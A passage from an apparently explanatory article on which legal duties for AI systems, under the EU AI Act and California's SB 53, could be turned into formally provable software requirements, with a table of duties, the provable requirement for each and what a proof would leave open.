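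Tan suggests recording who approved each formal definition and what happens when the evidence is insufficient. In a trial, an AI's design for part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Later calculations gave acceptable stress figures, but some did not meet the accuracy test set beforehand. The procedure referred those to an engineer to judge instead of counting them as successes. A regulator could ask for the same arrangement, so that providers do not present proof of part of a requirement as proof of the whole.

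### Which legal duties engineers could prove today

The duties that engineers could already turn into provable requirements mostly concern the software around a model:

| Legal duty | A requirement that engineers could prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | The tool never releases a score before it has logged the time, the version and the score | Whether the log contains what an investigator needs |
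| Keep logs for at least six months | The software refuses to delete newer entries | Whether someone can bypass the software |
| Have two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it (Article 14) | The system releases no match until two authorised accounts have confirmed it | Whether both people looked carefully |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | Every conversation begins with a notice | Whether people read it |
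| Be robust against errors (Article 15) | For a small network, changes below a stated size never alter the result for listed inputs | Other inputs, and large models |
| Avoid discrimination | For a small model, changing the sex field never changes the score | Discrimination through other details |
| Reach "appropriate" accuracy (Article 15) | None, because the right answers depend on facts outside the system | The whole duty |
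| Avoid harmful manipulation (Article 5) | None, because manipulation has no agreed formal definition | The whole duty |
| Reduce systemic or catastrophic risks (Article 55, California's SB 53) | Only particular limits, such as blocking an agent's access to the internet | Most of the duty |

The AI Act does not require a proof for any of these duties. A regulator could ask for one where the program is short and the duty is precise, as with the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. The regulator would then rerun the proof checker, compare the formal statement with the legal text, and look for ways around the program. It would also have to confirm, for example by attestation, that the program on the provider's servers is the one the proof covers.
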